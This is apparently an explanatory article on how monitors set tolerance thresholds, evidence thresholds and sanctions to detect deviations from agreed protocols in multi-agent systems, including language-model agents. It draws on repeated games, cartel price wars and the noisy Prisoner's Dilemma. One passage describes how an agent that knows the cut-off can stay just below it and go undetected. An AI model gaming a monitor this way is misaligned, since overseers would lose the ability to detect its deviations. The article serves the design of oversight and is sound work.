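# Tolerance thresholds for detecting deviations from agreed protocols in multi-agent AI systems

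## Deviations, errors and sanctions: the basic concepts

A multi-agent system is a set of decision-makers, human or artificial, that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. For example, radio devices may share a frequency band, pricing programs may sell in the same market, and language-model agents may divide up a task. Such agents often work under a protocol, which is the behaviour they have agreed on or a designer has assigned to them. A deviation is any behaviour that differs from the protocol, whether it is intentional, accidental or the gradual result of learning. A monitor, which may be another agent, a central authority or an automatic rule, checks compliance using only the traces that behaviour leaves, such as counts, prices, messages and finished work. A tolerance threshold is the boundary the monitor sets between ordinary variation in these traces and conduct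 that calls for a response.

### Why a trace does not settle the matter

Suppose a protocol lets each device transmit on a shared channel with probability 0.2 in every time slot. The choice is random because devices on identical fixed schedules would collide repeatedly. A compliant device transmits 20 times in 100 slots on average, but 14 or 27 times would be unremarkable, and no single transmission breaks the rule. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) starts from this difficulty, with players who agree on probabilities but observe only the actions drawn from them. A monitor in that position can be certain of a deviation only when an agent does something the protocol gives probability zero, such as transmitting on a forbidden band.

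Fixed behaviour can be just as hard to verify if the measurement is noisy. Capitaine and colleagues give two examples from outside computing. Financial auditors cannot usually observe manipulation in a single period, so they form a quantitative expectation of a firm's figures and investigate results that are statistically inconsistent with it. Anti-doping authorities compare an athlete's blood and urine markers over time with the natural variation expected in a clean athlete. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring, meaning that players observe signals related to conduct but never the conduct itself.

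Honest agents also make mistakes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) classified the failures of language-model agents in its own experiments and attributed 11.8% to disobeying the task specification and 7.4% to derailment from the task. These appear to be shares of all recorded failures, so they do not give the chance of a lapse per run. They are also not evidence of intent. Some failures may not even be the agent's fault. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier study by Cemri and colleagues of more than 200 traces, which attributed about 42% of failures to specification issues, including ambiguous prompts and badly specified roles. To an outside observer, an agent that misreads an ambiguous instruction looks much like one that ignores a clear instruction.

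In a team, it can also be hard to identify which agent deviated. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing a failure back to the responsible agent, reports an accuracy of 53% for data-processing agents in one system and 22% for agents that work with the web. According to the paper, the gap arises because a crashed script leaves a clear record, while search results are often ambiguous. A sanction aimed at the wrong agent deters nobody, so this low accuracy limits what even a well-tuned threshold can do in such a team.

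### Margin, evidence and sanction

A monitor makes three separate choices, and treating them as one causes much confusion. It chooses a tolerance margin, which is the size of deviation it will ignore, written as ε or η in the literature. It chooses an evidence threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before it declares a deviation. It also chooses a sanction, which is the penalty it imposes afterwards. For example, police using a speed camera may decide that driving 3 km/h over the limit is too minor to pursue, which is a tolerance margin. They may also subtract a few km/h from the reading to allow for radar error, which concerns the evidence. The fine is the sanction. A more accurate radar would be a reason to change the allowance for error, but not the 3 km/h margin or the fine.

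The margin has to be larger than zero for a mathematical reason as well as a practical one. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) constructs a two-player game in which one player could gain exactly η per round by switching to another action. The game has no noise, yet the number of rounds before the paper's test detects the problem grows without limit as η shrinks towards zero. A monitor meant to catch every deviation, however small, therefore has no fixed limit on how many rounds detection can take.

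Papers also differ in what the margin measures. Capitaine and colleagues measure behaviour, using the total variation distance between the probabilities an agent uses and the ones it agreed to. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. An agent that transmits with probability 0.3 instead of the agreed 0.2 is at distance 0.1. Gauthier and colleagues measure payoff, meaning how much an agent could gain by playing differently. Capitaine and colleagues show that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an agent that stays within distance ε of the protocol can gain at most ε on average, so a monitor can ignore small departures without letting agents gain much from them. But a small gain does not imply a small departure, because an agent can switch completely between two equally good actions and gain nothing. Whether such a switch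 matters depends on what the protocol is for.

Hypothesis testing provides the standard terms for discussing the evidence threshold. The null hypothesis, which the monitor assumes until the data contradict it, is that the agent complies. A false alarm (a Type I error) occurs when the monitor declares a deviation but the agent complied. A miss (a Type II error) occurs when the monitor fails to declare a real deviation. When monitoring continues over many rounds, the monitor often detects a missed deviation later, so a more useful measure is the detection delay, which is the number of rounds between the start of a deviation and its detection. Raising the evidence threshold lowers the rate of false alarms but lengthens the delay, and improving both requires more or better data.

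*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists several forms of sanction for artificial agents: penalties in the reward signal of agents that learn from rewards, loss of capabilities such as communication channels or tools, and restricted access to other agents. Each is meant to outweigh what the agent gains from misconduct. This works only if the agent responds to penalties, which a malfunctioning agent does not. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, therefore quarantines malfunctioning agents. Quarantine limits their influence but does not count towards permanent restriction, and they can return once repaired. The paper's argument that this keeps wrongful sanctions rare is informal, but distinguishing malfunction from misconduct is sensible. Quarantine does less harm to a wrongly accused agent, so a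 monitor can justify imposing it on weaker evidence.

### Equilibrium and regret

Whether a sanction deters depends on what the agents expect from one another, and game theory supplies the vocabulary for that. A game, in this sense, consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each agent that depends on what all of them do. In a repeated game the same agents play the same stage game many times, so that present conduct can bring reward or punishment later. The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, expresses how much an agent values the next round relative to this one. If an agent receives payoff u₀ in the opening round, u₁ in the next and so on, its discounted payoff is

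(1 − β)(u₀ + βu₁ + β²u₂ + …).

The factor (1 − β) rescales the total to a single round, so an agent that receives 3 in every round has a discounted payoff of 3. One can also read β as the probability that the interaction continues for another round.

A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its expected payoff by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. If agents randomise, they do so independently. Agents can also coordinate through a shared device that draws a combination of actions at random and recommends to each agent only its own action. The distribution the device draws from is a correlated equilibrium if no agent, having seen its recommendation, expects to gain by disobeying it while the others obey. For example, a driver who sees a green light has reason to go, and one who sees red has reason to stop, if the other drivers obey their lights. A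 coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker, requiring only that no agent expects to gain by deciding to ignore its recommendation before seeing it. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one.

Real agents seldom meet any of these conditions exactly. An ε-equilibrium, or approximate equilibrium, is a set of strategies from which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating alone. Allowing even a small ε can change the conclusions considerably. *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (2009), a paper by Roy Radner that first appeared in 1980, considers firms that compete for a known, finite number of rounds and are satisfied to get close to their best response. If the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, a cartel of any given duration is an approximate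 equilibrium. If there are many firms and the lifetime is short, every approximate equilibrium is close to ordinary competition. Here ε describes how much gain an agent will forgo, whereas a monitor's tolerance margin is a design choice. Both are often written as ε, and it is natural to set the monitor's margin no lower than the agents' ε.

A monitor can apply the same idea to a record of play by calculating regret, the extra amount an agent would have earned by a specified change to its past actions, with everyone else's actions left as they were. For external regret, the change is to play one fixed action throughout, while for internal regret it is to replace every occurrence of one action with another. Gauthier and colleagues recall the classical result that the joint record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria if every agent's average external regret vanishes over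 time, and the set of correlated equilibria if every agent's average internal regret does.

The clause about everyone else's actions is easy to overlook, and it matters for any monitor of cooperation. The Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a conflict between private and common interest, shows why. Each of two agents either cooperates or defects, and a usual choice of payoffs is this:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
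|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other agent does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round. Two agents that cooperate for ten rounds earn 30 each. Had one of them defected in every round against the same ten cooperative moves, it would have earned 50, so its external regret is 20. But if the other agent would have responded to the first defection by defecting from then on, the deviator would have earned only 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. A monitor that tests each round for equilibrium would flag both agents, even though they cooperated throughout. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to decide first whether the protocol is an equilibrium of the single round or of the repeated game.

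### The trigger strategy when everything is visible

The threat in that example is a trigger strategy. An agent follows the protocol as long as everyone else does and switches to a punishing action once it observes a deviation. If the punishment never ends, the strategy is called a grim trigger. The idea goes back to Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971); "supergame" is an older word for a repeated game. Fudenberg and Maskin, who extended the theory in 1986, describe his work as an early exception to the usual practice of studying infinitely repeated games without discounting.

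The condition under which the threat works takes three lines to derive. Let v be the payoff per round from keeping to the protocol, d the best payoff from a one-round deviation, and b the payoff in each round of punishment, with d > v > b. An agent that complies gets v. An agent that deviates gets d once and b ever after, for a discounted payoff of (1 − β)d + βb. Compliance is at least as good when v ≥ (1 − β)d + βb, and rearranging gives

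β ≥ (d − v) / (d − b).

The numerator is the temptation, and the denominator is the drop from the deviation payoff to the punishment payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, d = 5, v = 3 and b = 1, so β must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. An agent with β = 0.9 expects 3 from complying and 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 from deviating, so it complies. With β = 0.3, deviating is worth 3.8, so the threat of punishment does not deter the agent. Capitaine and colleagues use the agent's highest payoff anywhere in the game instead of d. The two are equal here, and in other games their condition is at least as strict.

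Results of this kind are called folk theorems. They state that sufficiently patient agents can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each agent at least what it would get under punishment. In this version, the punishment is an equilibrium of the single round, so the threat is credible because no agent gains by refusing to carry it out. Harsher punishments are possible, but the punishers may then need a separate incentive to impose them.

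The sanction can be shorter if the agents are more patient. A deviator gains 2 once, then loses 2 in each punished round (it gets 1 instead of 3). One round of punishment is never enough, because the loss comes later and counts for less. Two rounds suffice if β + β² ≥ 1, which requires β of about 0.62 or more. Three rounds lower the requirement to about 0.54, and endless punishment lowers it only to 0.5. With perfect monitoring, there is little reason to keep the punishment short because it never actually happens, but once false alarms are possible, every extra round lowers the payoffs of honest agents.

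Slow detection weakens the threat. If the deviator can collect a payoff of 5 per round for τ rounds before anyone reacts, the same calculation gives β^τ ≥ 0.5. A delay of ten rounds raises the necessary discount factor from 0.5 to about 0.93, and a delay of a hundred raises it to about 0.993. Capitaine and colleagues find the same effect in their general model, where β^τ replaces β and τ is the expected time to detect whichever deviation outside the margin is hardest to detect. A cautious evidence threshold slows detection, so agents must be more patient for the threat to deter them.

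All of this assumes perfect monitoring, which in a protocol that includes randomness means that the agents see each other's probabilities. Agents that see only the drawn actions have to replace the grim trigger's direct observation of deviations with a statistical test.

### The shared channel in numbers

The device discussed earlier may transmit with probability 0.2 per slot. A simple monitor counts its transmissions in a window of 100 slots and flags it at 30 or more. If the device transmits at the permitted rate and the slots are independent, the count X follows a binomial distribution with mean 20 and standard deviation 4, so the cut-off is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The probability of a false alarm is 1.12%, which is the sum of C(100, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(100−k) for k from 30 to 100, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k slots out of 100.

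By the same calculation, a device that transmits with probability 0.3, 50% more than the protocol allows, has a 53.8% chance of being flagged, so the monitor misses it in nearly half of all windows. At a probability of 0.21, the chance is 2.2%, close to that for an honest device. With this much data, the monitor in effect ignores an excess of 0.01, whether or not anyone chose that tolerance margin. The cut-off of 30 sets both the margin and the evidence threshold, and setting them independently requires a window whose length can be changed. With 1,000 slots and a cut-off of 250, the monitor would flag fewer than one in a thousand honest devices and miss fewer than one in a thousand of those transmitting at 0.3, but it would take ten times as long to reach its first verdict.

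The calculation also assumes that a deviating device still decides at random whether to transmit. A device that knows the rule can transmit exactly 29 times in every window, 45% more than its average share, without ever crossing the threshold. Its counts would not vary as honest counts do, but a monitor that only compares each count with 30 would not detect this.

### What happens when the monitor keeps testing

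A false alarm rate of 1.12% may be acceptable for one window, but monitors usually run for more than one. Over 100 separate windows, the probability that an honest device is never flagged is (1 − 0.0112)^100, or about 32%, so the probability that it is flagged at least once is about 68%. The probability that at least one of 100 honest devices is flagged in a single window is the same, provided they behave independently. If the sanction is permanent exclusion, an honest device is excluded after 89 windows on average. If two honest devices monitor each other under a grim trigger, their cooperation lasts about 45 windows on average.

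A stricter cut-off can limit the risk of a false alarm across many tests. Capitaine and colleagues divide the acceptable total risk by the number of agents under test, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below that total. The total risk can also be divided by the number of windows. For a total risk of 5% over 100 windows, each test can have at most a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, and the lowest cut-off that achieves this is 35.

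| Flag at | Honest device, one window | Honest device, at least once in 100 windows | Device at 0.3, one window | Mean delay for device at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 uses | 1.1% | 68% | 54% | 1.9 windows |
| 33 uses | 0.16% | 14% | 29% | 3.5 windows |
| 35 uses | 0.03% | 3% | 16% | 6.1 windows |

As the last column shows, protecting the honest device triples the time for which the deviating one goes undetected. Under the trigger condition, this longer delay requires more patience or a harsher sanction. For large systems, Gauthier and colleagues describe a less strict standard that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, rather than the chance of any false alarm. Under either standard, a monitor also needs the base rate, the share of all agents that deviate, to work out how likely it is that a particular flagged agent deviated.

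A stricter cut-off also wastes data, because it discards everything about a window except whether the count passed the line. Combining evidence across windows works better than demanding overwhelming evidence from one. Suppose the monitor keeps the cut-off at 30 but acts only on two flags in a row. The chance of acting against an honest device within 100 windows falls to about 1.2%, and the device at 0.3 gets its second consecutive flag after 5.3 windows on average. Both figures are better than under the 35-use rule.

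A monitor that pools all slots so far, repeats an ordinary test at the same error rate after each new one, and stops at the first rejection will, given enough time, flag every honest device. This happens because the error rate of an ordinary test holds only for a sample size fixed in advance. Gauthier and colleagues compare this repeated testing to p-hacking, the practice of re-analysing data until a significant result turns up. A monitor that may test at any moment needs a different kind of evidence measure, such as an e-process, which is unlikely ever to grow large while the agent complies.

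## Firms that infer cheating from a noisy price

Under a grim trigger, the first false alarm ends cooperation for good. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed a rule that avoids this by making the punishment temporary. They studied a cartel, a group of firms that agree to sell less than they would in competition to keep the price high. Each firm could earn more by secretly producing more than its share. The other firms cannot see its output, only the market price, which also falls when demand is weak.

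### The trigger-price rule

In the model, several firms sell an identical product. The price in each round is θ × p(X), where X is total output, p(X) is the average price at that output and θ is a random demand shock with mean 1. The firms never observe θ, which is independent across rounds.

The firms agree on restricted outputs, a trigger price and a length T. They produce the restricted outputs until the market price falls below the trigger price. They then switch to Cournot outputs, the Nash equilibrium of a single round, where each firm produces the amount that earns it the most given what the others produce. This price war lasts T − 1 rounds regardless of the price, and the firms then return to the restricted outputs. The trigger price is the evidence threshold, and the length and severity of the price war are the sanction. The rule has no separate tolerance margin, because any overproduction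 makes a price war more likely.

Green and Porter limit the model to industries that meet four conditions:

- The industry is stable over time.
- Firms choose only how much to produce, so they cannot single out a suspected cheat and punish it alone.
- Everything except each firm's own output is public, so all firms agree on whether a price war is under way.
- The signal that the firms monitor is imperfectly related to their conduct.

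### When the threat deters

Let v be a firm's expected profit per round from complying, and let g be the extra profit from cheating for one round. Let q be the chance that the price falls below the trigger when everyone complies, and q′ the chance when one firm cheats. Let V be the firm's total expected discounted profit when cooperation is in force, and W the total when a price war is about to begin. Unlike the discounted payoffs in the previous section, these totals are not rescaled to a single round. Here δ is the discount factor, as in most of the later literature.

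A firm that complies expects v + δ[(1 − q)V + qW]. One that cheats expects v + g + δ[(1 − q′)V + q′W]. Complying is at least as good when

g ≤ δ(q′ − q)(V − W).

The left side is the temptation to cheat. The right side reflects the expected loss from cheating, which raises the chance of a price war by q′ − q, and a price war costs the firm V − W. If monitoring is perfect (q = 0 and q′ = 1) and punishment never ends, the condition becomes the trigger condition of the previous section.

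The cost of a price war itself depends on how often one breaks out by accident. If b is the profit per round during a price war, Green and Porter's equation for a firm's total profit gives

V − W = (v − b)(1 − δ^(T−1)) / (1 − δ + q(δ − δ^T)).

Because q is in the denominator, frequent false alarms weaken the threat. A firm has less reason to protect cooperation that will soon collapse anyway.

A numerical example shows how this affects the choice of trigger. Suppose the price averages 100 when all firms comply and 90 when one cheats, and θ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a firm earns 3 per round by complying, 1 in a price war, and an extra 2 by cheating. Let δ = 0.95 and T = 11, so price wars last ten rounds.

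| Trigger price | q (all comply) | q′ (one cheats) | Average rounds of cooperation before a price war | δ(q′ − q)(V − W) | Deters a gain of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 30.9% | 71.1% | 3 | 1.83 | No |
| 90 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 6 | 2.36 | Yes |
| 85 | 6.7% | 28.9% | 15 | 2.25 | Yes |
| 80 | 2.3% | 13.3% | 44 | 1.44 | No |

Lowering the trigger from 90 to 85 more than halves the rate of needless price wars and still deters cheating. Lowering it to 80 makes them even rarer, but a firm that cheats then has an 87% chance of escaping punishment in any round, so cheating is profitable. The strictest trigger also fails to deter cheating, because price wars are so common that firms gain little from cooperating. The firms do best with the most lenient trigger that still deters cheating, which in this example is just above 83.

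This example gives each firm only one way to cheat. In Green and Porter's model a firm can choose any output, so the rule also has to deter small overshoots, which barely move the price. In equilibrium, the extra profit from producing slightly more must therefore equal the added risk of a price war multiplied by the war's cost. The output that maximises the industry's total profit may not meet this condition. A cartel may then do better to allow its members somewhat more output, which reduces both the temptation to cheat and the punishment needed to deter it.

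### Price wars without cheating

If the condition holds, no firm ever cheats, and every price war in the model is a false alarm set off by weak demand. The firms know this because each can work out what the others will find most profitable.

The firms punish anyway because the threat would otherwise disappear. If they ignored low prices, W would equal V, the right side of the condition would be zero, and each firm would gain by overproducing in the next round. The threat is also credible, because the Cournot outputs are an equilibrium of the single-round game.

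In Green and Porter's model, occasional price wars keep a cartel stable. Economists had often taken price wars as a sign that a cartel was breaking down, and some concluded that regulators need not intervene. More generally, a record of sanctions does not show how often agents deviated. If a monitor stops punishing because all past alarms were false, agents may then deviate for the first time.

The argument depends on the firms being unable to renegotiate. They would all earn more by calling off a price war they know to be undeserved, and a cartel whose members meet regularly could propose doing so. But if firms expect this, the threat of a price war no longer deters them from cheating.

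### Rarer and harsher punishment

Nothing so far shows that a fixed number of rounds at Cournot output is the best available sanction. In the example above, a trigger of 80 doesn't deter cheating if price wars last ten rounds, but does if they last 18. The average discounted profit per round is then 2.59, compared with 2.33 for a trigger of 85 and ten-round price wars. The longer punishment is worthwhile because very low prices are better evidence of cheating. A price below 90 is about three times as likely under cheating as under compliance, while a price below 80 is about six times as likely. At a trigger of 75, however, even an endless price war would not deter cheating.

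Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, found that the best arrangement that treats all firms alike needs only two output levels and two sets of prices. After a round of cooperation, one set determines whether the firms restart the best equilibrium or begin the worst one. During punishment, the other set determines whether they continue or return to cooperation, so the price war has no fixed length. The worst equilibrium can be harsher than ordinary competition. The firms never use an intermediate penalty because, as Pearce explains in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Green Porter Model and APS1986* (2010), punishing more mildly over a wider range of prices generally wastes profit, since the wider range distinguishes less well between good and bad behaviour.

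A later and more general paper by the same three economists, *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990), showed that under certain conditions an efficient equilibrium must have this all-or-nothing form. The result does not apply to every monitor, because it assumes that the agents know the distribution of the noise and follow the plan exactly. A designer who underestimates how often honest agents produce extreme signals would impose the harshest sanction far more often than planned.

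### A limit that no punishment rule can avoid

However well a group designs its punishments, weak evidence and impatience restrict what they can achieve. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved that in any Nash equilibrium

gain from deviating ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ],

with all three quantities other than δ averaged over the whole course of play. Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. If the only signal is whether the price fell below the trigger, it equals (q′ − q)² / (q(1 − q)), a quantity known as the χ²-divergence. Payoff variance measures how much an agent's payoff per round varies in equilibrium. It enters because future rewards and punishments can influence behaviour only if payoffs differ between good times and bad.

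The bound holds whether agents see the same signals or different ones, and even if a neutral mediator collects every signal and tells each agent what to do. A central monitor therefore cannot avoid the bound by processing the same evidence better. If a deviation's effect on the signals halves, detectability falls to about a quarter, and δ/(1 − δ) must be about four times as large to compensate. Earlier bounds considered each point in the game separately and were looser when agents are patient. Sugaya and Wolitzky's is tighter because an equilibrium that concentrates its rewards and punishments on behaviour at one moment must provide weaker incentives at others.

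They illustrate the bound with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player gets −1. A separate signal of each player's action is correct with probability π. With δ = 0.9 and π = 0.55, their formula caps the players' average payoff at 0.5. Raising π to 0.6 lifts the cap to about 0.87, while raising δ to 0.99 instead lifts it to 0.95. These are upper bounds, so actual equilibria may give lower payoffs.

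A partial converse shows that cooperation is possible when detectability is large relative to 1 − δ and signals distinguish one agent's deviation from another's. A price that depends only on total output cannot distinguish them, because overproduction of a given size has the same effect whichever firm is responsible. A Green–Porter cartel therefore has to punish every firm, and it loses some profit each time. For large groups, *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows that if each player's actions are subject to independent noise, cooperation is impossible when the information that monitoring provides per player is much smaller than the discount rate.

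### The railway cartel of the 1880s

The best-known test of the Green–Porter model concerns the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast. According to a 2022 MIT lecture by the economist Glenn Ellison, the railways hired a consultant, Albert Fink, to run the cartel. Fink announced an official rate each week and had employees count the loaded cars leaving Chicago, so the railways knew one another's shipments but not whether a rival was giving secret discounts. This is the reverse of the model, in which firms see the price but not the quantities. Green and Porter had suggested that a version in which firms monitor market shares would be closer to the original idea of secret price cutting.

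Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested whether the cartel switched between cooperation and price wars. He had 328 weeks of data on shipments and official rates, and the dates when the Great Lakes were open to ships, which carried some of the grain. His demand equation related shipments to the rate and to whether the lakes were open. His supply equation related the rate to shipments and added a constant shift for weeks of cooperation. The opening of the lakes directly affected only the demand for rail freight, and a switch between cooperation and price war directly affected only how the railways set rates, so each could help separate supply from demand.

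Porter identified the price wars in two ways. He used reports in the trade press, and he also treated the state of the cartel as unobserved and estimated from rates and shipments which weeks were cooperative and which were price wars. According to Ellison, rates in cooperative weeks were about 46% higher than in price wars by the first method and about 72% higher by the second. By the second method, rates averaged about 28 cents per hundred pounds in cooperative weeks and 16 cents in price wars, which took up about 28% of the weeks. A model with two kinds of pricing behaviour fitted significantly better than a model with one. In one episode the official rate fell from 35 cents to 16 in a week, which no plausible change in costs could explain.

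These results show that pricing changed abruptly, but a cartel that repeatedly collapsed and reformed would produce much the same pattern. The theory's distinctive prediction is that price wars follow signals that look like cheating. Porter could not test this with his estimates, because he treated the cartel's state each week as independent of its state the week before.

Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, let the chance of switching between cooperation and a price war depend on the current state and on suspicious patterns in the data. He also allowed for demand shocks that persist from week to week. His estimates imply that cooperation had about a 97% chance of lasting another week and that a price war had about a 7% chance of ending in a given week. If those chances stayed constant, a price war would last about 14 weeks on average. Porter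 had estimated that a 1% rise in the freight rate reduced shipments by only 0.8%, which would mean the cartel could have earned more by charging more. Ellison's corrected estimate was 1.8%, which is consistent with rates close to the monopoly level.

The evidence on what triggered price wars is weaker. They were more likely to start after one railway had an unusually large market share or after total shipments were unexpectedly high. Secret discounts would produce both patterns, but the patterns were only marginally significant. Ellison reckoned that a railway that cheated might have gained 10% in market share while raising the chance of a price war by only a few percentage points, which is too little to deter cheating. In the notation above, the estimated q′ − q was too small for the incentive condition to hold.

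One explanation is that Fink was too lenient and the railways did cheat. Ellison found suggestive evidence of cheating in periods of suspiciously high demand, although the model predicts that nobody cheats. Another explanation is that Fink used a better signal than any in the data, so the estimates would understate the real trigger. The data also contain official rates, so a price war may have begun with secret cuts a week or more before it became visible.

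Other causes are possible. Lobato and Walsh, in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, model a cartel that expects a large and lasting fall in demand when the lakes open. Even before the fall, the cartel cannot sustain the full joint profit because it has less future profit to protect. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, add data on grain markets and attribute the instability to unexpected shocks in those markets rather than predictable cycles in demand, which is closer to Green and Porter's account. There were only 8 to 11 price wars in the period, so the data provide little basis for choosing between these explanations.

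## The Prisoner's Dilemma with mistakes: how many lapses to forgive

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with mistakes, each player sees what the other did, unlike firms in the Green–Porter model, which have to guess their rivals' conduct from the price. The player still has to guess whether the other's move was intentional. The game is simple enough that one can calculate how much a player loses at each degree of forgiveness.

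### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recovered the original code of the 63 strategies in the second tournament and reran the tournament 25,000 times, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used above. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the runs.

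The result depends on the field of opponents, which Knight and colleagues found especially favourable to tit-for-tat. It also depends on players carrying out every move as intended. Suppose that two tit-for-tat players, A and B, are cooperating and A defects by mistake in round 10:

| Round | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cooperates | Defects (mistake) | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
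| B | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |

Each player now alternates between earning 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 instead of 3, until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake may restore cooperation or leave both players defecting. If mistakes are independent and occur at a constant rate, the pair eventually spends a quarter of its time in each of the four combinations of moves. The average payoff is then 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins. A lower error rate only postpones this. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, points out the same weakness when a player misreads the other's move.

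A grim trigger does even worse, since one mistake leads to permanent defection. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, reports that it finished 52nd of 62 entries in the second tournament, and last among the 39 that never defected first. Some opponents occasionally defected to see what would happen, and after that neither side returned to cooperation. The threat of permanent retaliation could not deter them because the grim player could not announce it in advance.

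### Three ways to stop the retaliation

A generous tit-for-tat player forgives each defection with some probability q and retaliates otherwise. If both players do this, retaliation stops the first time either forgives. With q = 1/3, a single mistake leads to two acts of retaliation on average.

A tit-for-two-tats player waits for two defections in a row before retaliating, so an isolated mistake has no further consequences. But an opponent can easily discover that defecting in every other round goes unpunished. That opponent earns an average of 4 per round, while the tit-for-two-tats player earns 1.5.

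A contrite tit-for-tat player accepts punishment after its own mistake. In the example above, A would cooperate in round 11 and not answer B's retaliation, so both would cooperate again from round 12. A deliberate defector gains nothing from this rule, because the contrite player still retaliates against unprovoked defections.

When only one player defects in a round, the pair earns 5 points instead of 6. A pair of tit-for-two-tats players therefore loses 1 point per mistake, a contrite pair loses 2, and a generous pair with q = 1/3 loses about 3. Unlike the other remedies, contrition requires the offender to know it made a mistake. If B misreads a cooperative move by A, A has nothing to be contrite about, and each player believes the other defected first.

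### How much generosity is safe

The usual formula for the largest safe forgiveness probability is

q = min{ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P) }.

T is the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment payoff for mutual defection and S the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating against a defector. Here T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The formula assumes that mistakes are rare and that players do not discount the future.

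Each term rules out one way of exploiting a generous player. An opponent that defects once and then cooperates gains T − R. With probability 1 − q, the generous player retaliates in the next round and the opponent loses R − S. The defection brings no net gain if T − R ≤ (1 − q)(R − S), or 2 ≤ 3(1 − q), which gives q ≤ 1/3. An opponent that always defects gets T whenever the generous player forgives and P otherwise. It does no better than by cooperating if qT + (1 − q)P ≤ R, or 1 + 4q ≤ 3, which gives q ≤ 1/2. The smaller limit is 1/3. No other plan needs checking, because a generous player responds only to the last move.

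Discounting lowers the limit because retaliation comes a round later than the gain. The first condition becomes q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)), which allows q up to 0.26 at δ = 0.9 but only q = 0 at δ = 2/3. The result at δ = 2/3 matches a theorem Axelrod cites, that ordinary tit-for-tat is a best response to itself only if the discount factor is at least max{(T − R)/(T − P), (T − R)/(R − S)}, which is also 2/3 for these payoffs.

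The formula gives an upper limit, but there are good reasons to stay well below it. The table shows the average payoff per round for two players with the same q when 1% of moves are mistakes. It also shows what an opponent could earn by exploiting such a player if there were no mistakes.

| Forgiveness probability q | Two generous players | Opponent that always defects | Opponent that defects every other round |
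|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 2.25 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.91 | 1.40 | 2.65 |
| 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | 3.00 | 3.25 |

Forgiving one defection in ten recovers most of the payoff lost to mistakes. Raising the forgiveness rate from 0.1 to 1/3 adds only 0.06 to the payoff per round and leaves no margin of safety against an opponent that defects every other round. At 0.5, that opponent earns more than it could by cooperating.

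Whether generosity is the best remedy depends on the other players' strategies. The philosopher Patrick Grim writes that Nowak and Sigmund showed in 1992 that generous tit-for-tat eventually prevails when errors are random and successful strategies become more common in the population. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared the remedies using tournaments, simulated populations and theoretical analysis. They found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, but that contrite tit-for-tat was better against players that had, because it restored cooperation quickly without risking exploitation.

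Wu and Axelrod also examined Pavlov, a strategy that changes its move whenever the last payoff was low, and found that it was not robust. Two Pavlov players recover from a mistake because the victim switches to defection, both earn 1, and both switch back to cooperation. But against an opponent that always defects, a Pavlov player keeps switching and cooperates every other round, so the defector earns an average of 3, as much as it would from mutual cooperation.

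### What people do when they know about the errors

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) distinguish leniency from forgiveness, though the word "forgiving" tends to be used for both. Leniency means not punishing the first defection, while forgiveness means returning to cooperation after a punishment. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient, whereas a player that waits for three rounds with a defection and then defects forever is lenient but not forgiving. In the terms used earlier, leniency raises the evidence threshold and forgiveness shortens the sanction.

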